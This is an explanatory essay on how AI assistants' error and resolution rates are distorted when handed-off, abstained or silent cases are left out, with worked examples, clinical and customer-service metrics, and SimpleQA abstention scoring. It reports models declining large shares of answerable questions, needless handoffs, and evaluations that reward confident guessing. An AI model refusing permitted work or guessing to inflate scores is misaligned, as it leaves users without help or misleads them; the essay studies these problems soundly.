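# Selection effects in reporting the performance and incidents of AI assistants

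## What a handoff is and how it drops out of the count

An AI assistant is a program, now usually a large language model with some software around it, that answers questions or carries out tasks for people, such as handling a shop's customer messages, writing code or reading patient records. Few assistants finish all the work they receive. They hand off part of it to a person or another program, and that part tends to contain the hard and risky cases, since difficulty and risk are common reasons for a handoff. Companies and researchers publish figures on how often assistants err or cause harm. If they compute those figures only from the work the assistant finished, the figures describe an easier set of cases than users brought. Statisticians call this a selection effect, an error that arises because the counted cases differ systematically from the uncounted ones.

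Here, a case is one unit of work that someone brings to an assistant, such as a conversation, a coding task or a patient. A handoff transfers all or part of a case from the assistant to a person or another system. A kept case is one the assistant finishes itself.

### How cases leave the assistant

The most familiar handoffs happen in customer service. For example, a shopper tells a store's chat assistant that the store charged her twice, and the assistant asks for the order number and transfers the conversation to a billing clerk. According to Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, the usual reasons for a transfer are that the issue needs judgment, approval, empathy, authentication, or access to a system the AI cannot use. Contact centres can count these transfers with software such as Amazon Connect, whose "AI Handoffs" metric is the number of contacts that AI agents handled and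 then escalated to human agents.

Hospitals could work the same way. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that audit patient records by answering questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent returns a verdict with a stated confidence, and the hospital needs a policy for which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician.

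The recipient can also be another model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request, for example about cybersecurity, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in Fable 5's place. A fallback is a handoff like this one, in which another model answers instead of the one the user chose. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice and that the reply carries the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic has kept the arrangement for a later version. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5.

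Sometimes nobody receives the case. If a Fable 5 user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation until she rewrites it or sends it to a different model. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a stop signal and no answer unless they have set up a fallback. Declining to answer is called abstention, and researchers studied it long before chat assistants existed. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) cites work on character recognition from 1957. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) formalises a version in which a second function determines, for each input, whether the output is the model's answer or "don't know". A case that nobody receives still has an outcome, because someone who asks about chest pain, gets no answer and decides to wait may come to harm.

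Finally, the user may take over without being asked. Programmers can interrupt Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the middle of a task. The Decoder reports that, in a study by Anthropic, new users interrupted about 5% of work steps and experienced users around 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, experienced users disproportionately take back work that was already going badly.

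### Numerator, denominator and coverage

An error rate is the number of errors or harms divided by the number of cases in which they could have occurred. Coverage is the share of all cases that the assistant keeps. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) calculates it by counting the cases in which the system accepts its own answer instead of deferring the case for review, then dividing by the total number of cases. Accuracy among accepted cases is then the share of accepted answers that are correct.

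The kept-case rate is the number of errors or harms among kept cases divided by the number of kept cases. The technical literature calls it selective risk. The all-case rate is the number of errors or harms among all cases, whoever finished them, divided by the number of all cases. A case that the assistant passes on is left out of both the numerator and the denominator of the kept-case rate. If 1,000 cases led to 28 harms, but the assistant kept only 800 of them, with 8 harms, a reader who sees only "8 in 800" can't tell that any cases are missing.

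Readers therefore also need the coverage, which they cannot infer from accuracy. In Chatrath and colleagues' clinical audits, two agents working alone scored almost the same, 72.8% for GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for Sonnet 5. Under the tested oversight policy, however, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases for agent and reviewers together to reach 76% reliability, while Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%.

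Average coverage can also mislead. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Its main performance claim, properly limited to those sessions, was that Fable 5 was effectively equal to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. But Anthropic's support page tells people who do cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates and advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research, so a biologist's coverage may be far below the average. An unvetted entry in the OECD's metrics catalogue sensibly recommends breaking the rejection rate down by subgroup and type of input, and pairing it with accuracy on the accepted items.

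Definitions and logs can also hide failures and handoffs. For its support agent Agentforce, Salesforce defines a resolution as an interaction that ends without a handoff to a human, and an abandon as a session that the customer leaves before asking a question. By these definitions, a customer who asks a question, gets a useless answer and closes the window counts as a resolution. Salesforce tracks resolutions that the customer has confirmed as a separate measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event and not in the text of the answer. An evaluator who did not search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

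### A thousand cases

Suppose 1,000 people each bring one case to an assistant. The assistant keeps 800 of the cases, 760 routine and 40 difficult, and 8 of these (4 routine and 4 difficult) end in harm. It hands off the other 200, 40 routine and 160 difficult, and 20 of those end in harm. The company publishes a harm rate of 1.0%, which is correct for the kept cases. But 28 of the 1,000 people, or 2.8%, came to harm, so a customer who takes the published rate as her own risk in bringing a case to this service underestimates that risk by a factor of almost three.

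The company then releases version 2, which hands off cases more readily. It hands off 400 cases and keeps 600. There are 3 harms among the cases it keeps and 25 among those it hands off.

| | Kept cases | Harms among kept | Kept-case rate | Handed-off cases | Harms among handed-off | Rate among handed-off | All-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 800 | 8 | 1.0% | 200 | 20 | 10.0% | 2.8% |
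| Version 2 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 400 | 25 | 6.25% | 2.8% |

The published rate has halved, but the same 28 people are harmed. Five of them are now counted elsewhere instead of against the assistant.

The arithmetic behind the table is an identity, true for any assistant:

all-case rate = coverage × kept-case rate + (1 − coverage) × rate among handed-off cases

Coverage times the kept-case rate is (kept ÷ all) × (harms among kept ÷ kept), which equals harms among kept cases divided by all cases. Likewise, the handed-off share times the handed-off-case rate equals harms among handed-off cases divided by all cases, so the two products add up to all harms divided by all cases. The sum is 0.8 × 1.0% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% for version 1 and 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 6.25% = 2.8% for version 2. Cases on which the assistant abstained and nobody else took over count as handed-off cases in this sum. Choe and colleagues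 use a sum of the same form for the no-handoff rate, which is the rate if the assistant had finished every case itself.

Extra handoffs can help customers. If the people who received the 400 cases had done better, with 18 harms instead of 25, the all-case rate would have dropped to 2.1%, and version 2 would have been an improvement for customers. But the company would have published 0.5% in either case.

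In the table, version 2 also looks better in both groups, with a lower harm rate among kept cases and among handed-off cases. The 200 cases that changed groups had a harm rate of 2.5% (5 in 200), which was worse than the average kept case and better than the average handed-off case, so moving them improved both averages. In medicine this is called the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the American comedian about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the state they moved to. *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race* credits Feinstein and colleagues with the term, which they applied to lung cancer patients. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* explains that when surgeons examine more lymph nodes, they find hidden spread in some patients who would otherwise have been classed as node-negative. These patients would have been the sickest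 in the node-negative group but are the healthiest in the node-positive group, so survival rises in both although no patient has benefited. Regrouping changes neither overall survival in the whole cohort nor the all-case rate.

Choe and colleagues produced the same kind of shift with a real model by running one image classifier at two settings on CIFAR-100, a standard set of pictures in 100 categories. Under the strict setting, it answered only when its top category had a probability of at least 0.8. Under the lax setting, 0.5 was enough. The strict setting scored 0.06 higher on the pictures it answered, on a scale where higher is better, but its coverage was 20 percentage points lower. The underlying predictions were identical. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) notes that rejecting more examples can lower the selective risk but also lowers coverage. The risk falls only if the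 model was more likely to get the rejected examples wrong than the ones it kept.

### Why more data does not help

Some of the uncertainty in a figure like 1.0% comes from chance. Another 800 kept cases might bring 5 harms or 12, and a standard 95% confidence interval around 8 in 800 runs from roughly 0.4% to 2.0%. With a thousand times the traffic, or 8,000 harms in 800,000 kept cases, the interval shrinks to about 0.98% to 1.02%. The extra data makes the company much surer of the kept-case rate, but the customer asked about the all-case rate, which is still 2.8%.

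*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) shows how large this kind of error can be. It compared surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official counts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A survey that recruited through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021. A more carefully recruited online panel, with about 1,000 responses per round, was 4.2 points off. The researchers calculated that the Facebook survey in April 2021 was no more informative about the national vaccination rate than a simple random sample of 10 people.

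They split the error of such an average into three factors:

error = correlation × √((N − n) ÷ n) × standard deviation

N is the size of the population and n the number of responses. The standard deviation measures how much people's answers differ. The correlation is between a person's answer and whether that answer enters the data, and it is the part that selection drives. The designers of the Facebook survey objected in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that the framework does not account for survey errors beyond sampling bias, so who responded may not explain all 17 points.

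The same formula applies to the 1,000 cases, with "the assistant kept the case" replacing "the person responded". For version 1, the correlation between being kept and ending in harm is about −0.22, the middle factor is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.165. Their product is −1.8 percentage points, which is the drop from 2.8% to 1.0%. Multiplying every count by a thousand would not change any of the three factors. Version 2 has a weaker correlation, about −0.17, but a larger gap, −2.3 points, because many more cases are missing. So a company can publish a more misleading figure even if its handoffs are less closely related to risk.

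### When the omission does no damage, and when it hurts the assistant

Rearranging the identity gives the size and direction of the gap:

all-case rate − kept-case rate = (1 − coverage) × (rate among handed-off cases − kept-case rate)

The gap closes when handed-off cases end in harm as often as kept ones. Suppose a company sends every fifth conversation to a person whatever its content, to train new staff. The handoffs are unrelated to risk, the kept cases are a fair sample, and the kept-case rate is an unbiased picture of the assistant. It also matches the all-case rate, provided the staff do about as well as the assistant would have done. Choe and colleagues call purely random abstention unrealistic, reasonably enough, given that the point of abstaining is to avoid the inputs a system is unsure about. (Some randomness is still useful, since it lets statisticians estimate the missing results.)

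Leaving out handoffs can also make the published harm rate higher than the rate for all cases. A bank's assistant might have no permission to change a customer's address, so every such request goes to a clerk, who rarely gets one wrong. If the clerk takes 200 of these easy cases, 1 of which ends in harm, and the assistant keeps 800, 27 of which end in harm, the published rate for kept cases is 3.4%, while the rate for all cases is 2.8%. The published figure then makes the assistant look worse than the service as a whole. Several of the grounds for handoff on Zendesk's list, such as approval, authentication and access to systems, could easily have this effect because they have little to do with how hard a case is.

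Handoffs can also make the people who receive the cases look worse than they are. Zendesk points out that once AI handles the simple order-status questions, the human queue may hold more billing disputes and policy exceptions, so a longer average handling time doesn't necessarily mean poor work. Similarly, of the 200 cases that version 1 handed to clerks, 160 were difficult. The harm rate among those 200 cases was 10%, the same as the assistant's rate on the difficult cases it kept, so it doesn't show that the clerks are ten times as dangerous as the assistant.

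## Three error rates for the same assistant

The kept-case and all-case rates measure actual outcomes, while the no-handoff rate describes what would have happened without handoffs. The three rates can differ widely for the same assistant, and which one a reader needs depends on what she is deciding.

Exact definitions take a little notation. Number the cases from 1 to N. For each case, let h be 1 if the assistant hands it off and 0 if it keeps it. Let a be 1 if the case would end in harm with the assistant finishing it, and 0 otherwise. Let r be 1 if the case would end in harm after a handoff, whether or not anybody picks it up, and 0 otherwise. Then, summing over all cases:

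kept-case rate = Σ (1 − h)·a ÷ Σ (1 − h)

all-case rate = Σ [(1 − h)·a + h·r] ÷ N

no-handoff rate = Σ a ÷ N

Each case is either kept or handed off, so a company observes *a* only for the kept cases and *r* only for the handed-off ones. It can calculate the kept-case and all-case rates from these values. The no-handoff rate also requires *a* for the handed-off cases, which the company has to estimate because nobody observed it.

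For example, a clinic's assistant might answer some patients' messages and pass the rest to a nurse. A patient who has received an answer from the assistant and wonders whether to trust it should look at the kept-case rate, because the assistant answered her message itself, though the rate is an average and her question may be harder than most. The clinic's director, deciding whether to deploy the service at all, should look at the all-case rate, because the patients whose messages went to the nurse are the clinic's patients too. If the director wants to run the assistant overnight, with no nurse on duty and handoffs switched off, she needs the no-handoff rate.

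### Where the rates come from

C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 are among the earliest on the reject option, which lets a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) decline an input. Chow studied the trade-off between errors and rejections. One common way to balance the two is to assign a fixed penalty to each rejection. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for a rejection, the program should reject any input on which its chance of error is above 10%.

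El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, described the trade-off with a risk-coverage curve, which shows the lowest risk achievable at each level of coverage. Risk is the average loss on the inputs the program accepts, so if every error has a loss of 1, risk is the same as the kept-case rate.

Suppose a program ranks 1,000 cases by how confident it is. If it keeps only the 500 it is surest of, it makes 5 errors, a kept-case rate of 1%. If it keeps 800, it makes 24 errors (3%), and if it keeps all 1,000, it makes 80 (8%). These are three points on the program's curve, and the one at full coverage is its no-handoff rate. With Chow's costs, the three settings total 55, 44 and 80, so keeping 800 is the best of the three. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a method that needs no cost for rejections. It sets a ceiling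 on the risk and keeps as many cases as possible without exceeding it. With a ceiling of 3%, the program here would also keep 800 cases.

A low risk alone proves little, because a program can achieve zero risk by rejecting everything, as El-Yaniv and Wiener note. They also prove that for linear classifiers, which separate two categories with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, a program that must never err has to reject every input for some distributions of inputs.

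The curve also leaves out what happens to the rejected cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, addressed this with what they call learning to defer. A standard method trains a classifier to minimise a total loss in which each rejection has a constant cost, γ. Madras and colleagues replaced that constant with the loss of the person or system that decides the case next. In the notation above:

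rejection loss = Σ [(1 − h)·a + h·γ]

deferral loss = Σ [(1 − h)·a + h·r]

Madras and colleagues trained with log probabilities, but if errors are counted as they are here, the deferral loss divided by N is the all-case rate. They proved that the two approaches are equivalent if the recipient has the same loss on every case, which real recipients don't. In one of their examples, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so an ordinary reject option would send those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. They conclude that developers should train and evaluate the whole pipeline and not just the model, although their experiments relied on partly synthetic data because real decision data was hard to obtain.

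An assistant can have a low all-case rate but a high no-handoff rate, and learning to defer can widen the gap between them. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out that learning to defer lets the classifier specialise in the cases it will keep and neglect the rest. Their example is online fraud detection, where analysts might review the most difficult 5% of purchases. If the analysts become unavailable, the classifier has to decide those purchases without having learned to judge them.

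The no-handoff rate corresponds to what Choe and colleagues call the counterfactual score. They imagine a customer comparing two image-recognition services, each with a free version that abstains on some images and a paid version that always answers. She can test only the free versions but wants to know which paid version is better. She can't work this out from accuracy on the answered images, because each service may have abstained on the images it would have got wrong.

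### A ranking that reverses

Suppose assistants A and B each receive the same 1,000 cases. A hands off half of them and B a tenth.

| | Kept cases | Harms among kept | Kept-case rate | Handed-off cases | Harms among handed-off | Rate among handed-off | All-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 500 | 30 | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| Assistant B | 900 | 9 | 1.0% | 100 | 9 | 9.0% | 1.8% |

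A's harm rate is less than half of B's among kept cases, and it is also lower among handed-off cases. Yet 32 people come to harm with A and only 18 with B, because half of A's users are handed off, with a 6% risk of harm, while only a tenth of B's are, with a 9% risk. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox: one option is better within every group but worse overall.

A patient who has already received an answer should still prefer that it came from A. A director choosing a service for all her patients should prefer B, at least with the staff who produced these figures. If better staff reduced the harm rate to 1% of the cases they received, there would be 7 harms in total with A and 10 with B. The all-case rate therefore depends on the staff as well as the assistant, and a clinic can't assume that another clinic's figure will apply to its own staff. Staff time also matters, since A sends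 them five times as many cases as B does.

The table does not show which assistant is safer when no one can take over. If A would have handled all 500 of its handed-off cases safely, its no-handoff rate is 0.2%, and if it would have mishandled all of them, the rate is 50.2%. B's rate is between 0.9% and 10.9%. The ranges overlap, so either assistant could be safer unattended.

### The argument for leaving handoffs out

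A company that publishes only the kept-case rate could defend the choice as follows:

1. An assistant's error rate should measure what the assistant did.
2. On a handed-off case, the assistant gave no final answer.
3. So a handed-off case should not count.

This sounds reasonable, and it is roughly right for some handoffs. To see which, take four messages to the clinic's assistant:

- A man reports chest pain. The assistant passes him to the nurse, who wrongly tells him to rest, and he has a heart attack at home.
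- A woman asks whether she can take her antibiotic with milk. The assistant would have answered correctly from the leaflet, but it passes her to the nurse, who is in a hurry and gets it wrong.
- The assistant tells a man to double his dose of blood-pressure tablets. He writes back that he feels faint, and the assistant transfers him to the nurse.
- At 2 a.m. a parent writes about a baby with a high fever. The assistant transfers the message to a queue that nobody reads until 8 a.m.

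Premise 1 is sound for a figure meant to describe the assistant, but handing off a message is also something the assistant did. For the man with chest pain, this was right. For the woman with the antibiotic, it led to a wrong answer she would otherwise have avoided, and it left the parent without help for six hours.

An assistant can also affect how well the recipient does through which cases it passes on and how it passes them on. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to sort images of galaxies that a model had deferred. People whose images came overwhelmingly from one category were less accurate on that category than people who saw a more balanced set. Lopsided sets can easily arise in practice. On a collection of chest X-rays, three deferral methods set to pass on about a tenth of all scans passed on between 38% and 48% of the scans in the rarer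 category. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, showed people wildlife-camera images on which a model had deferred and asked whether an animal was present. Participants did better when they learned that the model had deferred but did not see its guess. Some of the recipient's apparent errors may therefore come from the design of the handoff, though both studies used volunteers on image tasks, and the size of the effect among nurses or billing clerks is unknown.

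Premise 2 is true of the chest pain, the antibiotic and the feverish baby. It is also literally true of the blood-pressure tablets, since the nurse had the last word, but the man had already followed the assistant's advice by then, and advice can cause harm without being final.

Even if both premises were true of every handoff, the conclusion would also require that giving final answers is the only thing an assistant does that matters. That is false for three of the four messages. It is doubtful for the chest pain too, because leaving that case out gives an assistant that recognised the emergency and made the correct decision no more credit than one that never received the message.

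The argument does support the narrower conclusion that a handed-off case should not count as a wrong final answer by the assistant. This justifies publishing a kept-case rate if the company labels it as one and gives the coverage next to it, but not presenting that rate as the risk of using the service.

### Does counting handoffs punish caution?

A better defence of excluding handoffs is that counting them against an assistant gives its developers a reason to make it hand off less. The man with chest pain may then get an answer from the assistant when he should have got a nurse.

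The all-case rate does not have this effect by itself, because handing off a case lowers the expected rate whenever the recipient is less likely than the assistant to do harm. The problem arises when a company counts every handoff as a failure, or blames the assistant for every harm that follows one. Salesforce's resolution measure, for instance, covers only interactions that end without a handoff, so a team that treats it as a target has a reason to discourage necessary handoffs as much as unnecessary ones.

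The remedy is to grade the decision to hand off separately from what happened afterwards. A handoff was needed if the person or system available to take the case would probably have done less harm than the assistant, judging by what the conversation showed at the time. Whether the assistant made the handoff is a separate matter, which gives a table with four cells. Suppose reviewers read all 1,000 cases that A and B received, and find that 125 needed a handoff from either assistant:

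| | Handoff made | No handoff made |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff needed | Justified handoff (A: 120, B: 90) | Missed handoff (A: 5, B: 35) |
| Handoff not needed | Needless handoff (A: 380, B: 10) | Rightly kept (A: 495, B: 865) |

A missed only 4% of the handoffs it should have made (5 of 125), while B missed 28%. But A also handed off 43% of the cases it should have kept (380 of 875), against about 1% for B. A's 120 justified handoffs don't count against it, and its developers can see that the problem is the other 380. B's developers can see that their assistant should hand off more, despite its better all-case rate. An assistant that handed off every case would have a missed-handoff rate of 0% but a needless-handoff rate of 100%, and one that handed off none would have the reverse.

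In this table, the chest-pain case is a justified handoff and the antibiotic case is a needless one. The blood-pressure case is a justified handoff, but the earlier advice contained an error that needs its own entry. The case of the feverish baby is harder to classify because the log shows a transfer, but the parent needed someone who was awake, perhaps an emergency line, and the assistant did not provide one. A reviewer should probably record it as a missed handoff. The nurse's mistake in the chest-pain case still belongs in the all-case rate, because the man was harmed while using the service.

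Researchers have scored abstentions in similar ways. Choe and colleagues describe a measure by Condessa and colleagues that adds a classifier's accuracy on the inputs it answers to its inaccuracy on those it declines, so declining an input helps the score only if the classifier would have answered wrongly. The measure accounts for needless abstention but not for how well anyone else would have done. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) used a 50-item test in which the right response was sometimes to abstain, so it could detect both wrong decisions to answer and wrong decisions to abstain. When given instructions on when to abstain, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered when they should have abstained, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

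The test designers knew in advance which items called for abstention, but a clinic has to pay someone to judge which conversations should have been transferred. Reviewers can find needless transfers by reading the transferred conversations, but they also need a sample of the conversations the assistant kept to find the transfers it missed.

### Abstentions on factual questions

When a model abstains on a benchmark of factual questions, nobody else answers in its place, and whoever designs the score has to decide how much the missing answer matters.

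SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions on which each response is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, an ideal model would answer as many questions correctly, and as few incorrectly, as possible. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of its models, shown in the first three rows below. The last two rows are calculated from these results by dividing by the share of questions each model attempted.

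| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Incorrect | 26% | 75% |
| Correct among attempted | 46% | 24% |
| Incorrect among attempted | 54% | 76% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy on all questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini has much higher accuracy on attempted questions, but a model could score 100% on that measure by answering one easy question and declining the other 4,325. The kept-case error rates defined above are the shares of attempted questions answered incorrectly, 54% for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 76% for o4-mini. The shares of all questions answered incorrectly are 26% and 75%, which are the all-case rates if leaving a question unanswered does no harm. If GPT-5-thinking-mini had been forced to answer everything, its error rate would have been somewhere between 26% and 78%, so these figures don't show that it would have beaten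 o4-mini.

Subtracting a penalty for errors makes explicit how much they matter. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses L points, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher than o4-mini when L exceeds about 0.04. A user should therefore prefer o4-mini only if a wrong answer harms her less than about one twenty-fifth as much as a right answer helps her.

OpenAI's page summarises a 2025 preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which argues that language models state falsehoods confidently partly because training and evaluation reward guessing. A test that counts only correct answers gives no credit for abstaining, so a model can score higher by guessing. The worry about punishing caution therefore also applies to scores that developers already use. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes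 hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), examined ten popular evaluations and found only one that gave even minimal credit for indicating uncertainty.

They also showed how such scoring discourages a simple precaution, having a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. They tried it on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. The precaution lowered all four models' plain accuracy, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When they scored the same responses with a penalty of 1 per error, the precaution raised all four scores, with Gemini 3 Pro rising from 0.43 to 0.52.

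Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)·L points on average, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only if p is above L ÷ (1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With the rubric stated, the precaution improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, where the models used the second attempt to pick the better answer. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. But the researchers concede that users rarely state a threshold, and that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and abstained provides no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess".

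Several newer evaluations report abstentions separately or include them in the score. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones and divides by all questions, including those the model declined. Applied to OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, that formula gives −4 for GPT-5-thinking-mini and −51 for o4-mini. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, plots a measure of correct answering against the share of a model's non-correct responses that were abstentions. In the same SimpleQA figures, that share is 67% for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 1% for o4-mini. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) does not treat lower coverage as a failure unless the risk at that coverage is also known. That rule seems right for handoffs too.

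But more abstention is not always better. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, that each gave acceptable descriptions for 38.8% of questions. Llama made things up on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined far more often. Some other models declined about half the questions, including Claude Sonnet 4 (49%) and GPT-oss-20B (56%), which the researchers think can severely limit a model's usefulness. They suggest that a model that declines should at least tell the user where to find reliable information. The abstention then becomes a handoff if the user follows that up.

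## Cases handed to people

Companies that sell AI for customer service usually advertise the share of conversations their assistant resolves, rather than an error rate. They use several rates with similar names, which differ greatly in how they count conversations handed to a person. None of these rates measures what happens to the customer after the transfer. Experiments with clinicians and with volunteers sorting images suggest that this gap is serious, because people often do badly on the cases an AI passes to them.

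### Rates for customer service

Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells an AI agent called Fin. In its help pages, Intercom illustrates Fin's measures with an imaginary company, Examply, that had 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin was active in 750 of them, had the opportunity to answer in 500 (which Intercom calls "involved") and resolved 250.

The example stops there, so suppose that Fin escalated 150 of the other 250 involved conversations to a person. In another 60, the customer left after reacting badly to an answer, and in the remaining 40, the customer left before getting one. Most of the formulas below come from Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes*. Containment is a common industry term for the share of conversations that do not go to a person.

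| Rate | Formula | Examply | Conversations that go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | resolved ÷ involved | 250 ÷ 500 = 50% | Lower the rate only if Fin had a chance to answer first |
| Deflection | (resolved + left before an answer + left after reacting badly) ÷ involved | 350 ÷ 500 = 70% | Same as for resolution |
| Containment | 1 − (escalated ÷ involved) | 1 − 150 ÷ 500 = 70% | Same as for resolution |
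| Automation | resolved ÷ all conversations | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% | All lower the rate |

Of the four rates, only the automation rate includes every escalated conversation in its denominator. The other three leave out the 250 conversations in which Fin was active but staff took over before it could answer. Deflection and containment also count the 100 customers who gave up as successes for Fin. None of the four measures errors, so a customer who believes a wrong answer counts as a success in all of them.

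Some of the successes credited to an assistant also include human work. According to Dawn P's *Fin AI Agent Automation Rate*, a conversation still counts as resolved by Fin if a staff member approved Fin's draft or supplied the answer for Fin to send. It counts as escalated only if the staff member takes over from Fin. A company could therefore report 25% automation even if its staff checked every reply.

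One company can also use the same name for different formulas. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft calculates the resolution rate by dividing resolved sessions by "engaged" sessions, roughly those in which the user raised something. On another dashboard, Microsoft divides resolved sessions by all sessions. If 600 of 1,000 sessions are engaged and 300 are resolved, the rate is 50% by the first formula and 30% by the second. Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel* warns that the two products calculate similarly named rates differently. Salesforce's resolution rate is closer to what others call containment.

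### Fin's new denominator

Until mid-2026, Intercom divided Fin's resolutions by all the conversations in which Fin was active. For Examply, that gives 250 ÷ 750, or 33%. Intercom then removed the conversations that Fin had no opportunity to answer, and Examply's resolution rate became 250 ÷ 500, or 50%. The involvement rate, which is involved conversations divided by all conversations, fell from 75% to 50%. The automation rate is the product of the other two, so it stayed the same:

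750/1,000 × 250/750 = 500/1,000 × 250/500 = 25%

Intercom applied the new definitions to new customers' accounts from 25 June 2026 and to existing accounts between 1 and 8 July. Until 3 August, customers could switch their standard dashboards back to the old definitions. The number of resolutions and the bills did not change.

Intercom calls the removed conversations "constrained". In some, the customer raised a topic that the company had told Fin to escalate, or an automated workflow started before Fin could reply. In others, Fin reached a usage limit, a staff member stepped in, the customer asked for a person before asking anything else, or the customer said "Hi" and never asked a question.

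According to Fin's notice, the reason was that these conversations skewed both rates, which made it harder for customers to understand Fin's true performance and find ways to improve automation. The new reports show how many conversations were constrained and why.

The argument for excluding these cases is partly right. If Examply sends every refund request to staff, those requests are no evidence of how well Fin answers questions. A manager who sees only "33%" can't tell whether Fin answers badly or seldom gets to answer. The first problem might call for better help articles, and the second for fewer escalation rules. As with any rate that leaves out some cases, the exclusion is defensible if the rate is clearly labeled and the share of excluded cases appears next to it.

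But the new rate depends heavily on which questions a company lets Fin try. Suppose 100 of Examply's 500 involved conversations are about billing, and Fin resolves only 10 of them. Examply then writes a rule that sends all billing questions straight to staff.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution rate, new definition | 250 ÷ 500 = 50% | 240 ÷ 400 = 60% |
| Resolution rate, old definition | 250 ÷ 750 = 33% | 240 ÷ 750 = 32% |
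| Automation rate | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% | 240 ÷ 1,000 = 24% |

Fin doesn't answer any question better than it did before, and it resolves ten fewer conversations, so a ten-point rise in "true performance" is a poor description of the change. The rule may well be good for customers with billing problems.

Excluding customers who ask for a person first is the hardest exclusion to justify. Some people will always prefer a human, but others may ask for one because Fin failed them earlier. Leaving those customers out removes some of the consequences of Fin's failures from its record. Excluding customers who only say "Hi" is easier to justify, since nobody could have resolved those conversations.

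It is also unclear which rates changed. Intercom's notice mentions only the involvement and resolution rates. But its list of metrics also divides deflections and escalations by involved conversations, so on a literal reading those rates changed too, and Examply's deflection rate would have risen from 47% to 70%. A Fin figure from May 2026 may therefore use a different definition from one published in September.

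### When silence counts as success

The number of resolutions is also a problem because it includes cases that customers never confirmed were resolved. Intercom counts a confirmed resolution when the customer writes something like "Ok thanks" after Fin's last answer. It counts an assumed resolution when the customer leaves without asking for more help, which includes not replying for 24 hours.

If Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply, Intercom treats the conversation as abandoned and doesn't charge for it. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the resolution and the charge. But according to Fin's pricing page, Intercom counts a frustrated customer who gets an answer and leaves as an assumed resolution, and charges the company using Fin $0.99. This doesn't apply if Fin detects the frustration and escalates.

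A customer who goes silent may have solved the problem, given up or phoned instead. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020), a study of text-based contact centres, notes that customers can abandon a queue silently. *EduWild* (2026), which examines chatbots that teachers set up for students, records abandonment when a student stops responding before reaching the goal. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) looked at 67 episodes in which people asked an AI for shopping advice. In 49, the user sent no relevant later message, and in the other 18, no message showed whether the user had bought anything. The study treats all 67 purchase outcomes as unobserved, and it seems right to treat the outcomes of silent customers the same way.

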